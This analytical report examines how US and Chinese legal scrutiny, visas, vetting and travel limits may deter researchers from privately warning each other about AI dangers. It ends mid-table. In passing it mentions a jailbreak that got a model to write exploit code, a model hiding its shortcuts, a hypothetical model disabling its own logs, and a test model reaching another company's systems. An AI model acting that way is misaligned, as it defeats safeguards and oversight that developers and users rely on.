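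Citations to new papers fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to be cited. On a logarithmic scale, average citations to all publications fell by 0.87 among scientists without Chinese co-authors and by 0.96 among those with them. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9 per cent for those with Chinese co-authors. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5 per cent. For papers in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, publications fell by only about 2 per cent, while citations fell by about 10 per cent.

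The decline was no different at universities where the press had reported an investigation, so scientists were affected even without seeing a colleague under suspicion. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Those of Chinese heritage were the most reluctant. The pandemic makes the results harder to interpret, although the gap had begun to open in 2019.

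Aghion and colleagues made a similar comparison in China, matching researchers who had worked closely with American co-authors against others who had worked with Europeans. Those with American partners lost about 6 per cent of their citations and 9 per cent of their papers in leading journals. The average standing of their co-authors also fell, which suggests that they could not easily replace the Americans.

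These estimates cover all the restrictions of 2018, including the NIH inquiries. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) similarly cautions against blaming only the Trump administrations, because many other rules make it harder for American professors to work with Chinese nationals. Aghion and colleagues also mention that Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect using a similar design.

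| Study | People studied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, survey | 1,304 academics of Chinese origin in America | Fear and intentions | 65% worried about collaborating with China |
| Stanford SCCEI, on the same team's career data | Scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in America | Departures | 900 in 2010, 2,621 in 2021 |
| Jia and colleagues | 113,226 American life scientists | Papers and citations | About 2% fewer PubMed papers and 10% fewer citations for those with past Chinese co-authors |
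| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American or European co-authors | Citations and papers in leading journals | 6% fewer citations and 9% fewer leading papers for those with American co-authors |

None of these studies measured warnings. A joint paper takes months and usually requires money, paperwork and a university's consent, while a warning may take one phone call. A fall in joint papers or citations therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in warnings.

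### Whether private conversation escapes the chill

One could accept all these findings and still argue that scrutiny deters only open collaboration. The academic prosecutions were mostly about grant forms, which nobody has to fill in to phone a former classmate. Among the 445 respondents in Xie's survey who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal trouble over mistakes in their paperwork. An engineer at an AI company who has never applied for a federal grant has less reason to fear being prosecuted over such mistakes. Scientists might even talk more in private once joint projects become too risky.

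The same survey gives some evidence against this. Asked why they did not feel safe, 37 per cent said they feared that the American or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators over something they said or did, and 31 per cent feared that other people might report them to one of the governments. These fears apply to conversation as much as to research. The fears about the Chinese government also have some basis. Olsen described an indictment accusing Chinese officials of bringing a man's elderly father to the United States to warn that the family would suffer if the man did not return to China.

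These two results are less certain than the rest of the survey. In the Michigan survey, only 11 per cent gave retaliation against people close to them as a reason, and 8 per cent feared that others would report them. Its questions mentioned only the Chinese government, and the one about being reported covered only reports by other Chinese people, which may explain much of the difference. Between a small minority and a third of these academics may therefore be guarded in conversation because they fear informers or retaliation.

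Private talk also depends on open collaboration. Colleagues who write a paper together have a reason to call each other, and they learn whose judgment to trust. When collaboration stops, old friendships may survive, but fewer new ones form. The scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed were especially unwilling to begin new projects. The damage to private channels could therefore take years to appear, as senior researchers retire and younger ones have nobody in China to call.

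Fear may also affect what people say. A nervous researcher might still tell a friend to be careful with a certain training method, but refuse to explain why or put anything in writing. Prosecutors used Ding's WeChat messages against him, and investigators at Los Alamos treated a greeting from a Chinese colleague as a reason to suspect Wen Ho Lee. Scrutiny is therefore likely to discourage detailed messages, which a recipient could check, more than brief spoken remarks.

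### How much a small change in willingness matters

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 people at an American laboratory know of a danger, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling a contact abroad. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 64 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 18 per cent.

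With 200 people, the same loss of willingness would matter much less, because the chance of a warning would fall only from near certainty to about 87 per cent. Fear matters more when few people know of the danger, as is likely with a fault in an unreleased model.

One arrest can frighten everyone at once. Suppose that in half of all years a well-publicised case silences the whole group, and that in the other years each person has a 10 per cent chance of speaking. Each person's average is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 speaks is zero in the first half of years and about 88 per cent in the rest. That averages 44 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if each person had an independent 5 per cent chance every year. Even with 200 people in the group, the average could not rise above 50 per cent.

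Scientists may also stay wary for a long time. Before the investigations of 2026, Junming Huang, one of Xie's co-authors, said that scientists' attitudes had taken a year to change after the programme began and would take longer to recover now that it had ended, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*.

Adding people who fear the same thing helps little. In the example with 20 people, another 20 colleagues in California would raise the average only from 44 to 49 per cent. Suppose instead that five people in the company's London office also know of the danger, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of speaking even in years when an arrest silences the Americans. The average would rise to about 57 per cent.

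## Visas, staff vetting and access to models at American labs

A Chinese researcher on a work visa who loses a job at an American AI laboratory over a message to a friend in Beijing may have to leave the country, while an American citizen would only have to find another job. Foreign staff can also lose access to a laboratory's most advanced models, through a government order or the company's own security checks, and would then learn of fewer dangers to warn about.

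### What a worker on a visa stands to lose

Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which lets an employer hire a foreign professional for several years. The worker's right to stay depends on the job. If the job ends, the worker usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

| Status | If the job ends | After a trip abroad |
|---|---|---|
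| Citizen | No effect on the right to stay | Officers can ask questions but must let the person in |
| Permanent resident | No effect on the right to stay | Officers normally readmit the person, but a long absence can put the status at risk |
| H-1B worker | Up to 60 days to find a sponsor, change status or leave | Needs a valid visa, and a consulate can refuse to renew an expired one |
| Recent graduate working on a student visa | A total of 90 days' unemployment, or 150 on the longer scheme for science and engineering | Needs a valid visa, and Proclamation 10043 may block a return to graduate study |

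A US visa allows someone to travel to the border, while a separate status allows them to stay. An engineer can therefore work lawfully in San Francisco for years after their visa expires, but would need a new one to return from a trip home to China, and might discover a problem getting it only once there. Cautious engineers may stop making such trips and talk to old friends in China over WeChat instead of in person.

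Permanent residence would remove most of this risk, but annual limits for each country create long queues. Kraus (2025) notes in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that Chinese applicants might wait years even after paying $1 million for the "Gold Card", a proposed faster route to residence.

Being fired is the most likely penalty for most private warnings, and these rules make it more severe. They probably affect junior staff most. Companies have offered the best-known AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a researcher in such demand could find a new visa sponsor within 60 days.

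### Entry bans, revocations and the H-1B fee

Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its effort to put civilian research to military use. It exempts undergraduates and permanent residents and does not cover H-1B workers. The proclamation does not name the organisations, so a graduate of a Chinese university with military links may not know whether it applies to them until a consular officer decides. It has no expiry date, and Joe Biden left it in place throughout his presidency.

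In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". The announcement did not define either group. Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students were still welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. Because the policy is not a regulation, officials can apply it more or less strictly without changing any published rule. In 2026 the defence lawyer Robert Fisher described the government as increasingly relying on visa revocations, which suggests that officials are still using the power.

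In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. Officials later explained that the fee did not apply when someone already in the United States changed employer or extended their stay. However, engineers who lose their jobs and go home become expensive to bring back, an expense that a leading AI company can afford more easily than a university. The order set the fee to expire after 12 months, in September 2026, unless the president extended it, so an employer recruiting in Beijing after that needs to check whether it still applies.

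Kraus also describes a proposal to cap students' stays at four years, although doctorates normally take longer. In a survey of international students who planned to take an American doctorate and stay, 18 per cent said they would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and 31 per cent said "probably" not. People often don't do what they say they would, and early figures for 2025 showed enrolment falling less than some observers had expected. Students who did come and needed more than four years would have to apply for an extension, which would give officials a new occasion to look into their contacts.

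None of these measures was designed with AI laboratories in mind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy". But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to directly restrict foreign staff at one AI company.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report.

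At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required a licence to send either model abroad or make it available to any foreign person inside the United States. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

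Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. It also stopped its foreign staff from using them.

Under the deemed-export rule, permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a Chinese-born engineer with a green card should have been free to continue. Anthropic's phrase, "any foreign national", would include that engineer. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not tell which description was right.

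Nearly a week later, many employees still did not know why the government had acted, NDTV reported, citing The New York Times. DW reported that the order could also have kept the models from staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that if the same rule applied to other labs, it might become illegal for them to develop their most advanced models, because so many foreigners work on them.

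Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cover all foreigners everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that Lutnick had stretched export law, which governs the transfer of technology, to cover the mere use of a model.

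Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Beijing company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If so, Chinese citizens at Anthropic had lost access to their employer's model over an ability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that Commerce Department testers found its safeguards very strong.

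On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had promised officials earlier access to its most capable models. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

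This settlement covered only those two models. Another letter could bar foreign staff at any company from a future model overnight. The episode might also discourage warnings inside the United States, because it began with a report of a fault. A Chinese engineer who finds another fault may wonder whether they will lose access to the model if they report it.

Anthropic did open one useful route. Outside researchers can now use HackerOne, a service that handles reports of software flaws, to tell Anthropic about ways of getting round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Like the Apache Software Foundation's address for security reports, it is open to strangers. But it covers only one type of fault, and it does not pass reports from Anthropic to other laboratories.

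### A proposed ban and an offer of vetting

Administration officials had earlier floated a broader measure that would bar foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced AI models, according to Just Security's summary of a report by The Information. Companies objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that Trump issued on 2 June. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that the letter to Anthropic had revived fears of a crackdown.

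A week before that letter, Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" aimed at protecting the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging test attacks and "assisting with personnel vetting".

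Vetting is therefore optional for both the agencies and the companies. The memorandum does not specify which employees they would check or what would happen to someone who failed, and it does not require agencies to publish any agreements they reach. A Chinese engineer might not know whether the government had taken part in a decision about their job.

Companies have a legal reason to want the help. When a California employer hires an outside investigator for a background check, state law generally requires the employer to describe the check, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

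Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold such evidence from the company and give it only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but an employee could lose access because of a friendship in Beijing without learning which friendship caused concern. Other staff would not know which friendships were acceptable, so they might end all their friendships there.

### Security checks inside the laboratories

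AI companies have already tightened their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It says it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

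Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Most of the lab's first named recruits were born in China, so the group probably has many ties to both countries. The restriction reduces the number of other Meta staff who would hear of a failure there, but it does not stop the lab's researchers from calling friends abroad.

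The companies have some reason for concern. In a stock-market filing in November, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure existing staff.

Just Security recommends that laboratories adopt the "technology control plan" that defence contractors and chip-makers use to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. The plan's checks become stricter as an employee's access grows.

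| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Ability to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or to disable its safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and a review of foreign influence, loyalties and finances |

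Laboratories would also log employees' queries to internal models and the models' outputs. Other industries record who opens which file, but an AI model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. The logs would not capture a remark to a friend over dinner, but they could show that an engineer ran an unusual test the day before calling Beijing. That might look suspicious even if the engineer only wanted to confirm a danger. The logs could also help clear someone whose queries were unrelated to a leak.

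### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer

Amid fears of spies inside AI companies, an OpenAI engineer became a suspect in October, though he had no reported connection to China. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at the company since July 2025. On 30 September staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several days, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

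The FBI arrested him on 9 October on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, though they said he could face "additional serious charges". OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Much of the argument over detaining Alfozan before trial concerned his contacts abroad. Prosecutors said he frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated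 with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the engineer, who is suspected of spying on OpenAI, held as a flight risk. In November prosecutors also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported that he left custody that month on a $1 million bond and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. Prosecutors asked a court on 25 November to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* said a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

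If the allegations are true, vetting only for ties to China would have missed him. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) drew the more general lesson that companies should limit what each employee can access.

Headhunters in Beijing routinely contact people at American laboratories, and some Chinese-born engineers will have answered politely or flown home on leave. Neither is a crime, but an engineer could learn from the bail dispute that prosecutors could cite both as reasons to keep someone in jail after an arrest for something else.

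### The Senate and the national laboratories

Some senators want nationality-based limits at the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose research includes AI and advanced computing. In June Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, both Republicans, wrote to the energy secretary about access by Chinese nationals. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) gives the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used laboratory facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

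One scientist could appear in several of these counts, so their total may exceed the number of people involved. The counts measure access, not how often anyone stole anything. The senators called the figures evidence of "systemic exposure" and wrote of Chinese nationals "infiltrating" the laboratories. They also asked how the department takes China's National Intelligence Law into account.

Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025 to restrict access to the laboratories by nationals of countries the United States regards as adversaries, and were still pressing the department to act 15 months later. The bill would not govern private companies such as OpenAI, but it could still reduce contact between AI researchers. Much of the laboratories' unclassified work can be published, and a Chinese visitor can discuss it with American colleagues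 more freely than a company engineer could.

### Whether vetting would break the ties that warnings need

Vetting individuals has an advantage over excluding a nationality because a Chinese citizen who passes the checks can keep working on an unreleased model, and so can still discover a danger in it. Kraus, who thinks only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, also prefers vetting to tighter immigration rules. If companies did no checks, another theft like Linwei Ding's could lead the government to impose the ban it considered in 2026.

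The checks' review of "substantive contacts" comes from American arms-export rules, under which such contacts include regular travel to a country, business or financial ties, and continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, this covers a weekly call to a former classmate at Moonshot as well as one to a mother in Shanghai. Many people might drop the classmate to keep a job, though few would stop calling their mother. Professional friendships, which are the most useful for passing on a warning, would therefore probably suffer first.

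The pressure would also fall on the wrong people from a safety standpoint. Under the tiered scheme, only staff who query unreleased models would face questions about their friends, and they are the most likely to see a new failure.

Supporters of vetting can answer that foreign contacts need not count against employees who disclose them. A Just Security article proposes adapting the US government's security clearance guidelines for laboratories' most sensitive jobs. Among the factors that can reduce concern under those guidelines are that the contact is casual and infrequent, which rewards an employee for letting a friendship fade, and that the employee promptly reported contacts as required, which allows the friendship to continue. A laboratory would do less harm by emphasizing reporting than by encouraging employees to keep their distance.

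A lab could tell staff in writing that a declared professional friendship will not by itself end their access to models. The case of Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos suggests that declaring a contact can protect an employee, because a meeting he had failed to report later counted against him. But a list of declared friends shows investigators whom to question first after a leak, so some staff would rather avoid such friendships.

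The number who would react that way is uncertain. The best comparison is with American universities, where perhaps one in ten scientists with recent research involving China withdrew from a collaboration because of the China Initiative. Engineers at AI companies might give up more contacts than those scientists did, because a review of their contacts would directly affect their jobs. They might also give up fewer, because a private friendship is easier to keep than a joint project.

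### What staff outside the sensitive tests would know

According to Just Security, even laboratories with good vetting will probably keep some Chinese nationals away from tests that try to draw out weapons-related answers, because the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data. Excluded staff would not learn, for example, that a model had given dangerous advice on making a biological weapon, though they could hardly have shared the details lawfully if they had.

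They could still learn of many other failures. Google discovered in a small training run that a model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts, and an engineer in the invented example might notice a model switching off its own logs during ordinary work. Access to everyday training matters more for noticing faults like these than access to weapons tests.

Cybersecurity tests are harder to separate. The test in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also revealed a failure of control that other developers would want to know about. A rule barring Chinese staff from all cyber tests would have kept them from seeing that failure first-hand. A ban on using frontier models would leave them with little to report beyond what colleagues told them.

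Excluding Chinese citizens without green cards would not remove every possible sender of a warning, because many researchers with ties to China are American citizens or permanent residents. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 30 of whom have close colleagues in China, and picks ten at random to run a test. The chance that at least one of the ten has such a tie is about 98 per cent. If the laboratory first excludes 20 of the 30 because they are Chinese citizens without green cards, the chance falls to about 76 per cent. The remaining researchers with ties to China would not risk losing a work visa by speaking.

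## China's limits on travel and disclosure

A leading engineer at DeepSeek who wants to visit a friend at an American laboratory may need the Chinese government's permission to leave the country. Since 2025 the government has tightened its control over such trips and over the technology that staff can take or send abroad. It has published some of these limits as law, but others are known only from press reports that cite anonymous sources, so a researcher cannot look them up before deciding whether to travel.

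### From advice to permission

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the reasons were concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The Journal added that officials feared Washington might have an executive detained to gain leverage in negotiations. Canada had arrested Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at American request in 2018. Soon after the Journal's report, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had given up their passports to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company.

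Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026 some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel anywhere abroad. According to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), they included founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose them by rank or by role. China had held the passports of some academics and state-company executives for years, but similar controls at private AI firms were new.

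In September the limits were extended to some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. Travel was not banned outright, and the requirement may not apply to every restricted person's family. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which quotes more of the Bloomberg report, says officials planned to add more people to the list over time.

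| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | Anonymous sources |
| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff give up their passports | Anonymous sources |
| May 2026 | Travel approval for top staff at private AI firms | Anonymous sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Outbound investment rules take effect | Published law |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit and entry provisions take effect | Published law |
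| 28 September 2026 | Travel approval for some spouses and children | Anonymous sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI, with registration from the same day | Published notice |

### What the published travel rules say

The outbound investment rules limit how investors can use their staff to move controlled technology out of China. Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, covers sending technical personnel abroad, organising work overseas, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training. Investors may not transfer banned technology in any of these ways, and they need authorisation to transfer restricted technology. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) compares this to the American concept of a deemed export and notes that individual directors and compliance staff can face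 fines.

An engineer who phones a friend is not making an investment, so Article 13 probably does not cover the call. But the rules include individual residents of China as possible investors and leave the details for individuals to later regulations. A company with offices abroad may also find it simplest to comply by forbidding all informal technical advice to foreigners.

The exit and entry provisions let the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar someone from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) points out that this kind of ban has no fixed time limit. If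 someone commits an offence abroad that endangers national security and interests, a central department or the government of their home province can ban them from leaving for six months to three years after they return.

Lawyers and human-rights campaigners emphasise different parts of this text. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, stress that a technology-related ban requires a violation, so officials may not restrict someone solely because of their occupation or employer. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that officials can punish conduct abroad with "no court, no charges, no defense, and no verdict", and that the person may learn of the ban only after returning. Both descriptions are accurate, because officials need a violation but decide for themselves whether one took place. Under Article 6, they must normally give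 written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold both the reasons and the explanation if providing them might affect national security.

Article 4 does not require AI staff to ask permission before a trip. The approvals that Bloomberg describes must therefore have another basis, perhaps secrecy rules or direct instructions to companies. The authorities also reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI start-up Manus from leaving China in March 2026, six months before the provisions that CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade controls, regards as a clear legal basis for such bans.

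### Secrecy, espionage and data laws

Researchers do not need an exit permit to make a phone call, but other laws govern what they may say. Chinese law defines state secrets as matters of national security and interest that officials have classified by a legal procedure. These can include matters of science and technology. Officials would not normally classify an ordinary training failure at a private company, but they might if the company was working for the armed forces.

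Sharing information with foreigners can be a crime in China even if nobody has classified it. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation or individual. The usual sentence is five to ten years, with less for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state and the people is particularly grave. China's highest court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. An engineer could not easily predict whether a fault in one of the country's best AI models would count as intelligence.

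The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data other than state secrets if they relate to national security and interests. It applies to people who pry into such material as well as people who supply it. An American who pressed a friend for details of an unpublished AI failure could therefore face legal risk on a later trip to China.

Since 2021, China has had a separate offence of unlawfully giving trade secrets to a foreign organisation or individual, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Chinese prosecutors do not need to show a link to a foreign government, whereas US prosecutors must do so for economic espionage. A Chinese engineer who described a confidential training method to a friend at Google could face this charge even if the friend wanted the information only for safety work.

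Data laws mainly affect the most detailed warnings. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and the files that reproduce a failure might include such data or users' private conversations. In September the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. An engineer who describes a failure without sending files avoids most of the risk under these laws.

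### Duties to report software flaws

The flaw-reporting regulation made famous by Alibaba's Log4j penalty also bars people who look for software flaws and publish them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A researcher in Hangzhou who finds a flaw in an American company's software can report it to that company, as Chen Zhaojun did with Apache, but telling a friend at another American company that uses the same software could break the rule.

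The regulation is meant for security holes in hardware and software, and it is unclear how far it covers misbehaving AI. A model that an attacker can trick into running malicious code clearly has a security hole. A model that switches off its own logs because its training rewarded speed may not, although a cautious company lawyer might treat it as if it did. The company would then have to report the problem to the industry ministry within two days, and the ministry would learn of it well before a contact abroad lawfully could.

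### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Exporters must register their deals until a final catalogue takes effect.

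The proposed limits would cover the most capable Chinese models. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The exemption for public technology should apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose files DeepSeek has published, and to the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so it cannot use the exemption.

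A conversation between friends does not appear to be an export under this notice. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, and in other cases the ministry specifies. American law is broader and treats almost any release of controlled technology to someone abroad as an export. Song and Guan nevertheless advise Chinese companies to ask whether "oral communications" could count as a cross-border transfer, and an employer who follows that advice may forbid such conversations.

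The level of detail an engineer shares also matters. Saying that a model switched off its logs reveals nothing about its core technology, but the full training set-up of a model like ERNIE 5.0 might be restricted. Some safety tests could also be affected, because the draft would restrict AI techniques for finding software flaws, and a laboratory might use the same techniques to measure how dangerous its model is.

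### The National Intelligence Law

American critics of research ties often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask people for such help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

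Many American officials read Article 7 as requiring Chinese citizens to spy on request, wherever they live. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun rejected that reading in a 2018 opinion for Huawei. It argued that the law's safeguards limit the duty and that the law does not let the state order companies to build backdoors into their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because Chinese courts would not stop the security agencies from demanding more. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreigners have made too much of Article 7 but agrees that the state can pressure people without it.

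For someone sending a warning, Clarke's and Daum's point matters more than the exact meaning of the article. An American who tells a friend in Beijing about a failure should assume that the Chinese government could learn of it, with or without this law. That may be harmless or even useful if the failure is a training mistake that state laboratories might otherwise repeat. It is worse if the message describes how to bypass a model's safeguards. The law's existence is not evidence that any particular researcher has received a request, and the law does not forbid a researcher in China from warning a foreigner.

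### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials describe many of the same dangers as American officials. State media present the export controls as a result of China's progress. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China once mainly imported technology but now exports it too, so it needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". They say that exchange can continue as long as exporters follow the rules. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The official aims of the exit and entry provisions include protecting both travellers' rights and national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

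Manus gave officials an example of what they feared. The company developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale. In the government's view, an American competitor had nearly acquired a Chinese team and its methods simply because the team had moved to Singapore.

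Concern about AI safety may also play a part. In July Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that it was unclear whether the talk of AI export controls came from worry about misaligned systems or about leaking know-how. The rules fit the second explanation better, because none makes an exception for warning a foreign laboratory about a danger.

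The travel limits could also drive away the talent they are meant to keep. Nusca reports that Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If many leave, American laboratories will have more researchers with friends in China, but more of those friends will have trouble leaving the country to see them.

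### Warnings to China and warnings from China

| | From an American laboratory to China | From a Chinese laboratory to America |
|---|---|---|
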